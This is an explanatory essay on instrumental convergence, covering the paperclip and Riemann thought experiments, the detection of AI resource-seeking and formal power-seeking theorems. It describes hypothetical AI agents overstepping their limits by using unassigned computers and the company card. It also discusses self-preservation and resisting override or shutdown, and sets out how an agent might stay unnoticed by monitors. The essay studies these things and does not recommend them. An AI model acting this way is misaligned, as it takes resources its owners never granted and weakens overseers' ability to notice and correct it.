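# Goal-directed AI: whether its search for resources would be noticed, and how far it could predict itself

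## Goals, resources, traces and self-prediction: the basic ideas

A goal-directed system, or optimiser, chooses its actions by how well their expected results serve some objective. A chess program is a narrow example, since it compares moves by how likely each is to lead to a win. Much of the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns machines that can plan more broadly, in the ordinary world of money, computers and people. Many writers expect such a machine to gather computing power, money and access almost regardless of its objective, because these help with nearly anything. This expectation is called instrumental convergence, because systems with very different aims would share many intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

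An AI that gathers resources on any scale uses electricity, hardware and bank accounts, most of which already belong to somebody, so people might notice. An AI that plans must also forecast its own later behaviour and the results of its actions, and it is not obvious how far any planner can do that.

### The paperclip maximiser and the Riemann machine

The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom argued that a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. In Bostrom's example, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing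 the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The story assumes that the machine is very powerful, since Bostrom supposed that the first superintelligence might have no rival and could block any attempt to stop it.

The other standard example is a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, is supposed to have suggested that such a program might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The suggestion reached a wide audience through Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Russell and Norvig concluded that even a program meant only to play chess or prove theorems needs safeguards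 if it can learn and alter itself. *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, quotes the passage and reports that the book is used at 1200 universities. The attribution to Minsky is second-hand, and *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, says only that the idea "possibly" came from him.

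In the *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, Minsky (1984) expected that people would eventually tell programs what they wanted and let the programs work out how to do it, once someone had invented new ways to express intentions to a machine. He warned that the more freedom people give a servant to choose its methods, the more they risk accidents in which they learn too late that it misunderstood their goals. He thought the worst risk came from programs that make themselves steadily more powerful, because the slightest carelessness in their design could put the machine's goals ahead of ours.

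Both machines come from thought experiments, not forecasts. Bostrom called the paper a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas" and claimed only that a paperclip maximiser is possible, while allowing that a superintelligence devoted to serving humanity is possible too. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly paperclip maximizer)* credits the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with the first mention of the idea. According to that article, paperclips suit the thought experiment because nobody is likely to build such a machine and nobody has strong feelings about paperclips, as people do about curing cancer or winning wars. A dull goal keeps attention on the reasoning. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reported that Bostrom wanted to expose flaws in how people picture superintelligence, which they tend to imagine as an especially clever mathematics nerd.

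A common objection to the paperclip scenario is that it sounds stupid. Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), which draws on an interview with Bostrom, asks why a machine far cleverer than people would take them literally instead of understanding what they meant. The usual reply is that a machine can understand a request without having it as a goal. LessWrong accepts that covering the planet with paperclip factories would be stupid for a human, because humans also care about life, love and variety. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no such reason to stop, and changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips. This reply shows that a machine could understand its makers perfectly and carry on, but it gives no reason to think that anyone will build a machine with a goal like that. Salon was right to expect machines to understand what people mean, since present language models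 usually do. The current dispute is over whether machines will reliably act on that understanding.

The Riemann hypothesis, the open problem in Minsky's example, has since been proved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, recounts how the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved it in November 2026. The communities that maintain the proof-checking software Lean and its library verified the proof. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind it runs from 6 October to 16 November. Unlike the AI in Minsky's example, Claude did not take over the planet's resources to find the proof. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether this was the beginning of superintelligence.

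That is only weak evidence against the thought experiment, because Claude was helping a person who had asked for help, not pursuing the proof as its only aim by whatever means it chose. But the episode does bring out an assumption in Minsky's story. A proof is finite, unlike "as many paperclips as possible", so a machine built to find one has a reason to seize the Earth only if it might need that much computing. Proving the hypothesis turned out to need vastly less. No person or machine could have been sure of that before the proof existed, and a sufficiently single-minded machine might have gathered the extra computers just in case.

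### Goals, side effects and self-prediction

A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. Someone who buys a train ticket to visit a sister has the visit as a final goal and the ticket as an instrumental one. If the sister turns up at the door, they no longer need the ticket. In the two stories, the final goals are unrelated, one being paperclips and the other a proof, but both machines end up seeking the planet's resources. More resources give a system more power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from its present position. Later theorems make this notion exact.

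A side effect is a result of an action that the agent did not aim at, whether or not the agent foresaw it. A neighbour who starts a leaf blower at seven on a Sunday morning aims to clean the drive, and waking the street is a side effect. Human extinction is a side effect in each of the thought experiments because the machine uses up things that people need to live, without any hostility towards them. Whether a machine foresees a harmful side effect affects what could prevent it. If it foresees the harm and goes ahead, something is wrong with its goals, and teaching it more about the world will not help. If it fails to foresee the harm, better goals alone will not prevent it.

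Self-prediction is an agent's forecast of its own future actions or their results. Someone who puts a second alarm clock across the room has predicted that they will switch off the first one half asleep, and has planned around it. People do this without much insight into their own workings. Minsky remarked that we rely on rough analogies instead.

The Riemann proof provides a small example of a machine predicting its own abilities badly. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Claude put the chance of such an effort succeeding at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". The estimate covered only 40 days, which makes it slightly more reasonable. Claude later said its largest error was failing to consider why anyone would ask, since the question was itself some evidence that the proof might already exist. Human forecasters also did poorly. The forecasting site Metaculus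 predicted a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. The example therefore does not show that machines are especially bad at judging themselves, because their abilities had changed quickly and both human and machine estimates had lagged behind.

### The AI agents of today

The evidence about real systems, including the incidents of 2025 and 2026, mostly concerns AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text) running in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool such as a web browser or a command line, other software carries out the request, and the model reads the result and writes its next request. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour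 more likely. Developers often run the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside.

This is close to the arrangement that Minsky foresaw in 1984, when "intention-understanding programs" would write the software and people would only express their wishes. It is less like the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would keep its goal, because a system whose top goal is X will not change that goal to Y if doing so makes X less likely. But he limited the argument to machines with "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal", and observed that humans may have no top goal at all. Developers do not write a top goal into a language model. They choose the tasks and the scoring, and training strengthens whatever tendencies score well. An agent that has learned to finish tasks may be pursuing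 the finished task, the high score, or nothing that should be called a goal.

Yudkowsky's account of the paperclip story fits this situation better than the popular version. According to LessWrong, he has since said the story was meant to be about people trying to give a machine one goal, while its internal processes settle on another that looks completely arbitrary from outside. Many readers instead took it to be about a machine told to make paperclips, so that the fault lay in the instruction. A badly chosen goal is usually called an outer alignment failure, and a machine's failure to properly adopt the goal it was given is called an inner alignment failure. An inner failure is harder to spot in advance because the instructions can be perfectly sensible.

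### What it takes for someone to notice

If an agent starts to gather resources, at least three things have to happen for noticing to do any good. Somebody has to see a trace, meaning any physical, commercial or digital effect by which someone could notice the activity. Someone has to attribute the trace correctly to the AI system, and someone has to act on it in time. It makes sense to speak of detection only when all of this happens.

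An AI agent that sorts invoices in an office of forty people might, to finish sooner, start using computers that nobody assigned to it.

In one version, the AI borrows the office's desktop machines at night. The office keeps no logs of what they do, the rent includes electricity, and every machine is idle again by morning, so even the careful accountant and strict manager see no sign of it. The machines draw extra power and warm the rooms slightly, but this goes unnoticed because nobody in the office measures either.

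Now suppose the agent rents computers from a cloud provider on the company card. The monthly bill goes up by £900, and the accountant notices the same week. But the design team has just started editing video, which also needs rented computers, so the accountant assumes they caused the increase. The manager would have shut the agent off within the hour if anyone had mentioned the increase.

Or the accountant asks a technician, who compares the times on the bill with the agent's activity and identifies the cause on Thursday. Only the manager can withdraw the agent's access, and she is on leave until Monday. By the time she reads the technician's message, the agent has committed the firm to a one-year computing contract, so the response comes too late even though the trace was clear and the technician explained it correctly.

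For detection to succeed, someone must see a trace, attribute it correctly and act in time. The chance of detection is the product of the chances of these steps, each taken given that the earlier ones succeeded. If each chance were 90%, an invented figure, detection would succeed about 73% of the time. A large operation is easier to detect because it leaves many traces. If it left ten, each with an independent one-in-five chance of leading to action, the agent would have about an 11% chance of escaping detection.

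Independence is a strong assumption, though, because the same accountant reads every bill in that office, and an explanation that satisfies the accountant about the first £900 will probably do so for the next. Attribution is also difficult with AI agents, even when they conceal nothing, because their permitted and unpermitted work goes through the same accounts and tools and looks much the same at a glance.

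### How the questions connect

If instrumental convergence holds for real systems, they will tend to seek resources, and doing so leaves traces. The more a machine expanded beyond what its owners gave it, the more dangerous it would be and, other things being equal, the easier to notice. But people who notice may interfere, so staying unnoticed can also be an instrumental goal. Whether a system would expand openly, expand quietly or hold back therefore depends partly on what it expects people to see and do.

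To stay unnoticed on purpose, the office agent would have to know that the accountant reads the cloud bill, that the video project offers a convenient explanation, and that the manager will be away. It would also have to predict its own behavior, because a plan for next month depends on what it will do then, perhaps after an update or after taking on work it does not yet know about. It cannot deliberately cover a trace that it did not foresee leaving, though it may still go undetected through luck or because nobody was looking.

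An AI system's poor foresight does not always help the people monitoring it. A system that intends neither to hide nor to do harm can still do serious damage through side effects it never considered. A system that predicts itself badly also cannot give its developers a reliable warning, however honestly it answers their questions. The developers have the same trouble, because they must decide which traces to look for before they know what the system will do.

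More computing power may improve a system's forecasts, which gives it one more reason to gather resources. More computing power also means more chips drawing more electricity, which people outside the system can measure.

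## Why very different goals call for the same means

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro offered a general explanation of why machines with goals as different as making paperclips and finding a proof would both seek resources. Bostrom restated it more carefully in 2012, and philosophers have since tried to work out how much of it holds when the reasoning is made exact.

### Four means that suit most goals

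Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, starts with a robot that only plays chess. Omohundro predicted that unless its designers took great care, the robot would fight any attempt to switch it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. His *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that filing a tax return helps people with many different aims, although nobody has a drive to do it.

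Bostrom paired the argument with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This is the idea behind his paperclip maximiser.

A chess-playing robot has a reason to preserve itself, because it can't play once someone switches it off. The same is true of a system with any goal that extends into the future, provided the system could advance that goal by continuing to exist. It need not value its own existence. Bostrom added that software can copy itself, so the survival of any one copy may matter little as long as something with the same goal carries on. The reasoning fails for a system whose only goal is to end its own existence, an example from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*.

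*Keeping one's goals.* A chess robot and a paperclip maximiser both have reason to keep their goals, since changing them would mean less chess or fewer paperclips. Omohundro allowed some exceptions. For example, a system might adopt a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms the system itself, and let others see this desire to deter attacks. In Gallow's counterexample, a system has two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing it replaces that goal with a desire to press the right one, and pressing the right one switches the goal back. Since the system cannot press the left button even once without giving up its goal, it gives up the goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* and deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

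*Self-improvement.* A better search algorithm improves every later game, but a botched change could spoil them all, especially if it altered the robot's goal. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study their own workings closely before changing them, which would require self-prediction. He doubted that barriers to self-modification would help, since a system that could not edit its own code might build another program to do the work. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives one exception, a system whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may gain little from being cleverer, and that the sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after fixing itself permanently to a rock.

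*Resources.* Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any project, and Omohundro thought a system would have no particular reason to care whom it hurt in getting them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder among the ways of getting them from others. Even a system with a modest goal could keep seeking resources. Bostrom imagined one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again, as long as this had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do. A system whose goal was to use as few resources as possible would not do this. Neither would the one in Gallow's example, whose goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, because stopping to gather computers would delay the milk.

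These exceptions do not refute Bostrom, who claimed only that the four means suit "a wide range of final goals", and hardly anyone will build a machine to be stupid or to destroy itself. The milk example is a bigger problem for the argument, because most of what people ask of machines is also limited, wanted soon, and achievable with what the machine already has. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues that if your goal is good chess, and more resources would help you play better, you should try to get more, but it leaves out the drawbacks of getting them.

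The argument also assumes a system with a consistent goal. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to remove inconsistencies from its preferences because they waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste petrol. Bostrom was less sure, since an inconsistency does little harm to an agent that never meets anyone who exploits it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also doubts that exploitation would force every capable agent to have a consistent goal, though he adopts the assumption because it is standard.

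### How strong a claim the risk argument needs

Bostrom moved in a single sentence from the claim that certain things would help with many goals to the claim that many agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the sentence apart and adds a stronger claim that he thinks the case for catastrophe needs:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as resources, would improve the chances of success for a wide range of goals.
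- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Goal Realization is fairly easy to accept, but it does not establish Goal Pursuit. Gallow notes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the money more than the time it would take. Some people objected that a superintelligence would face lower costs. Gallow replied that a cost is something an agent does not want, so calling the costs low assumes something about what the agent wants. That seems only partly right, because the risk of failing is also a cost, and greater ability reduces it for nearly any goal.

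Thorstad uses himself as an example to show the difference between Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He very much hopes to receive his monthly salary, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Like most people, he also finds world domination unappealing.

The risk argument he has in mind comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. As Thorstad restates it, Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

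1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with enough power and agency to matter.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems of this kind, meaning ones with the goals people intend, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
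5. This problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on those before it, so the probabilities multiply, as they did with the steps of detection. Goal Realization alone does not imply anything about how any system will behave. Goal Pursuit could be true even if AI agents routinely bought a little more computing time than they should and nothing worse happened. Anyone who predicts full disempowerment has to show that at least some systems would go much further.

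### What follows if goals are random

Gallow asked what anyone could predict about a superintelligence without knowing what it wants. He called it Sia, represented its desires as a score for each way the world might turn out, and assumed that it always chooses the act with the highest expected score. He then treated the scores as random draws, independent of one another. Every possible world has the same average score, and its score is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below that average.

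On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either act in a single choice between two, even if one is to seize a data centre. Gallow found three biases, which appear only when Sia has more than two acts to choose from or further choices to make.

If the scores also follow the same normal distribution, Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts have certain outcomes and a third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. The value of the toss is the average of two scores, and averages tend to land near the middle, so the toss is less often the best or the worst act. Sia chooses the toss about 30% of the time and each of the certain acts about 35%.

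In many simple cases, Sia is also more likely than not to keep its desires. Suppose it will later choose between *a* and *b*, but could first change itself into something that would certainly choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it can choose whichever it likes better, so it will change itself only if "change and get *a*" scores higher than both "keep and get *a*" and "keep and get *b*". When all three scores come from the same distribution, the chance of that is one in three.

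Lastly, Sia tends to prefer choices that lead to more choices. If it sees ten prizes, one a day, and may take only one, it takes the first only if that is its favourite, and the chance of that is one in ten.

This preference for later choices can work against survival. Gallow gives the example of a game of Russian roulette in which the safe option ends the game, while surviving a shot brings another chance to play. Most of the possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so a Sia that commits to a whole plan in advance will probably pull it. Gallow also found no general bias towards resources or self-improvement. Making itself cleverer may even leave more to chance, because Sia cannot know what it will choose afterwards. In a reply to critics, Gallow said that plans with more choices benefit from being more numerous but suffer from being less predictable, and that he had no idea which effect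 would be stronger in the case under discussion.

Gallow's assumption that scores are independent is easy to challenge, because a system that gives a high score to a world with a billion paperclips will almost certainly give a high score to a world with a billion and one. Gallow accepted that this was the place to object, but he fairly asked critics to say which distribution he should use instead. He also lets Sia care about how a result comes about. A machine that calculates the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize more computers, even if it would end up with more digits. Real systems may well have such preferences. But if every route gets its own random score, we lose much of what people mean by a useful means, which is a better way to reach the same end.

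### Power as a range of options

Tarsney also assumes ignorance about the final goal, but he lets different routes lead to the same outcome and does not require outcomes' scores to be independent. He assumes only that a goal is as likely as the same goal with two outcomes' scores swapped, that no set of goals is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent among all outcomes.

Tarsney describes a position by the lotteries available from it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. "Wider" can mean several things, and he proves a result for each of four versions. In each result, a random agent, whose goal is drawn in the way just described, chooses between positions A and B.

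| A gives more power than B if | The random agent |
| --- | --- |
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others besides | is more likely to choose A, but not certain to |
| A extends B's range in every direction | chooses A with probability 1 |
| B's lotteries fit inside A's after relabelling the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A |
| B's lotteries fit strictly inside A's, away from the edges, after relabelling | is more likely to choose A, but not certain to |

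Suppose one drinks machine sells only tea and another sells tea or coffee. If agents' preferences are random, half prefer coffee and use the second machine. The other half prefer tea and pick a machine at random, so about three quarters of all agents use the second machine. Now suppose one machine dispenses tea, coffee or soup with equal odds, while another lets agents tilt those odds slightly towards any of the three. Every agent with a preference among the three chooses the machine with adjustable odds.

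Several of Omohundro's drives fit this scheme. Survival gives an agent more power because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it, while a surviving agent could usually get much the same result by doing nothing and has other options too. Free information never reduces an agent's options, because it can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power come closest to extending its range in every direction, although Tarsney admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization". The result also covers gains that carry some risk, because an agent will accept a small chance of a bad outcome to extend its range in every direction.

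But most real choices involve trade-offs, and then the options often cannot be ranked by power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents in every case. For example, an agent might have to choose between two positions when there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, it can eliminate any one outcome and face equal odds of the other nine. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving each of the others at 1 in 12.

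An agent that is easy to please, and finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible, gets an expected score of 1 from the power to eliminate and about 0.92 from the power to promote, so it would choose the power to eliminate. An agent that is hard to please, with one perfect outcome and nine worthless ones, would choose the power to promote, because it gets about 0.25 from promoting and 0.11 from eliminating. Nobody can say which position is more powerful, in any sense that predicts behaviour, without knowing something about what the agent wants.

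This problem does not arise with absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could rule out the terrible outcome and secure the perfect one, so the easy and the hard to please would both want that power. Nobody will have that much power, but expected scores change smoothly, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining such power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or trying to get it would mean giving up or risking a great deal. The claim may predict little in a crowded world like the present one, because even the most powerful people cannot hope for absolute power, and seeking power brings risks and rules out such things as a quiet private life.

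The theory is most informative about agents that do not exist yet. Today's agents operate in the crowded world, so a lack of interest in power among them is only weak evidence against the theory, and any grab for resources may reflect particular habits from training.

One agent can also gain power without others losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and will not give way, which is the situation that matters if machines have goals that people dislike.

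### How misaligned would a system have to be?

Developers train systems for particular purposes rather than drawing goals at random, and the more common informal argument for catastrophe starts from that fact. Thorstad calls it the argument from misalignment. Its premises are that people will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents and that these agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity.

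Thorstad objects that "misaligned" covers too much. An agent that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an agent must care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that an achievable amount of it outweighs the disempowerment. Thorstad considers the main reasons for expecting such severe misalignment and finds them too weak.

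An AI may end up with bad goals because its developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Goals may also generalise badly. An agent trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Complex systems are also hard to inspect, and an agent with bad goals might have reason to mislead its developers about those goals.

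Thorstad replies that these failures come mostly from very simple systems. A language model is trained on text about nearly every human concern, and he expects broader training to narrow the range of errors, much as it does in people. He put Russell's cancer case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he described as far from the best, and it refused to give anyone tumours, citing sensible moral reasons.

The chat is weak evidence, because it shows only that the model recognises the right answer in conversation, and the worry is about what a system does when it acts. Thorstad's point about simple systems is better. The bucket and the keys show that training can produce an unintended goal, but we can't infer from them how often it produces one that outweighs the fate of humanity. Still, catastrophic goals could be unproven without being unlikely, and Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail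 to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He also criticises the formal theorems about power-seeking, which raise separate questions.

### Whether "some" is enough

The best reply is that Carlsmith's fourth premise is only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways, whereas Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns a wide range of agents. Banks need vaults even though most people would not rob them. If each of a hundred separately designed systems had a 1% chance of seeking power on a dangerous scale, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would do so would be about 63%. Tarsney similarly remarks that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent has power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about.

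The 1% figure is invented, and failures in different systems are probably not independent. Developers use similar methods and run many copies of each model, so a dangerous flaw might appear in nearly every system or in none. This correlation lowers the chance of at least one failure, but it makes any failure worse because more systems would share it.

Weakening the fourth premise also makes the argument depend more on the fifth. A single rogue system, watched by people and surrounded by many well-behaved systems, is in Tarsney's crowded world, where it may have little chance of gaining near-absolute power. Carlsmith needs either a system far ahead of all its rivals or a flaw that many systems share to get from "some" rogue systems to full disempowerment.

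The reply does not make convergence unnecessary either. Thorstad explains that people defend the third premise, that alignment is hard, partly by saying that it is difficult to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. Developers have a way round this problem if short, limited tasks like fetching milk cover most of what people want from AI, but much less of one if people want agents to run companies or research programmes for years. Tarsney quotes Carlsmith as saying that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", so an agent with problematic objectives will generally have an incentive to gain it, other things being equal. That seems right for an agent with a long-term project, though Gallow and Thorstad dispute how often other things are equal.

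In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to make the case without relying on random goals. If a goal takes time to achieve and people can override the agent at any moment, the possibility of an override lowers the agent's expected success, whatever the goal is. Clark argues that even a goal of human welfare may give an agent reason to make overrides less likely, since it can do that without hurting anyone. He concedes that the direction of an incentive isn't enough to predict behavior without knowing its size. The argument also covers only agents that treat their goal as settled. An agent that is unsure of its goal and expects people to correct its mistakes has a reason to keep the override.

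Thorstad's restraint about banks comes from his other values, and whether an AI system has comparable values depends on its training. Observing its behavior may not reveal whether it has them. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, in a situation where helping people is the best way to calculate more. It would help them reliably until it expected to calculate more digits without helping.

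## The power-seeking theorems and what they assume

Much of the dispute over instrumental convergence is about vague phrases such as "a wide range of goals". Between 2016 and 2023, researchers published four papers that try to replace such phrases with proofs. The best known, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), proves that in many simplified environments most goals favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. How much we can learn about AI from this result depends on how the paper defines "power" and "most".

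### Choices, rewards and power

A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of an agent making one choice after another. At each step the world is in one of a set of states, and the agent picks one of a set of actions. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. Each state has a reward, a number measuring how much being in that state counts towards the goal.

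A discount rate, written γ and set between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ<sup>t</sup> times its full amount, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35%. A policy is a rule that says what to do in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. Such a policy need not involve any thinking, since it could be a long table that lists a correct move for each state.

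Turner and colleagues treat each reward function, meaning each way of assigning rewards to states, as a possible goal. To measure the power of a state, they take a probability distribution over reward functions, work out how well an optimal policy would do from that state under each one, and average the results:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

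Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of state $s$ under an optimal policy for the reward function $R$, and $\mathbb E$ is the average over reward functions drawn from the distribution $\mathcal D$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

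### A robot at a fork

Suppose a robot stands at a fork in a corridor. The left path leads to a closet, and the right path leads to a landing with doors to a kitchen, a library and a greenhouse. The robot stays for good in whichever of these four rooms it enters. The corridor and the landing carry no reward. Nobody knows the robot's goal, so each room gets a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

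If γ is close to 1, the extra step across the landing hardly matters, so the robot should go wherever the reward is highest. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, and three are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. The closet has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the landing has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

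Small changes to the example alter the result a good deal:

| Change | Probability that right is optimal |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75% |
| Merge the kitchen and the library into one end state | 67% |
| Merge all three rooms on the right | 50% |
| Split the closet into three end states: light on, light off, light flickering | 50% |
| Fix the closet's reward at 0.9 | 27% |
| Lower γ to 0.5 | 37.5% |

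The 3/4 depends on a judgement about which differences matter. Merging or splitting outcomes changes how many count as different under the goals, but not the building itself. A robot whose goal depends on the temperature of a room may treat the kitchen and the library as the same outcome, and few useful goals would depend on whether the light is on in a locked closet.

In the fifth row, a developer rewards the robot for parking in the closet. The closet's power is then 0.9, higher than the landing's, even though the robot can only stay put there. The formula measures how well an agent can expect to do, which matches the ordinary idea of having options only when the distribution does not favour particular states.

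### Shuffling the rewards

Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by taking any reward function and considering every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If the four end states have rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0, there are 24 arrangements. The 10 is on the right in 18 of them and in the closet in the other six.

The same method works for distributions. The distribution in which the closet always gets 0.9 has four shuffled versions, one for each end state that could get the fixed reward. In three of them that state is on the right, and going right is optimal about 91% of the time. Most versions therefore favour going right, but the one the developer built, which gives the closet the fixed reward, does not.

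The main theorem concerns an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, which amounts to setting γ to 1. It requires a symmetry in which swapping some pairs of states, and leaving all the others alone, turns every long-run outcome on the left into one on the right. Swapping the closet with the kitchen does this. Any outcomes that lie in neither direction must share no states with those that do. Under these conditions, for any reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour going right as favour going left. The reverse claim is false because the library and the greenhouse are left over after the swap.

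Such models usually represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead settle permanently in either of two other states, the theorem implies that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among states, it is optimal to end up somewhere other than shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* illustrates this with a position in Pac-Man where going left means death by ghost and the other directions lead to thousands of possible outcomes. Staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, although most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

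The symmetry is easily broken. If each door on the landing sometimes jammed permanently, no choice on the right would match the certainty of the closet, and the theorem would not apply, even though going right would still usually be better. The authors proved a version that holds at every discount rate, but they concede that its symmetries are hard to satisfy. Tarsney, whose own results avoid such symmetries, argues that theorems can give only limited support to instrumental convergence if they make substantial assumptions about the environment or the agent's goals.

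The claim that optimal agents seek power is also not true by definition. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads towards three end states and has a power of 3/4, while another leads towards only two of the three and has a power of 2/3. The second action is still optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because the first is a detour unless the agent prefers the end state that the second can't reach.

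### What the other three papers add

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, ask what an agent would do to places it does not care about. They divide the universe into regions and give the agent resources to use in each. Extra resources never make the agent worse off, since it can leave them unused. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action that gives back whatever it uses and at some point yields more, such as building solar panels that generate more energy than it took to make them. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without the region's resources, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. The same holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

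Their example is a universe made of binary digits. The agent can burn a digit, which permanently destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a digit. It wants as many 1s as possible, and 1s in some regions count for more than those in others. If the region where people live counts for nothing and there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, the agent burns all of that region's digits or all but one. If the region counts for something, the agent still interferes with it, turning many of its digits into 1s and burning nearly all the rest.

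The authors admit that these theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious, but the theorems do show why one common reply is insufficient. People sometimes say that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because there is so much energy elsewhere. But the agent could take both, so someone who makes this reply also has to show that stripping the Earth would use up more resources than the agent would gain.

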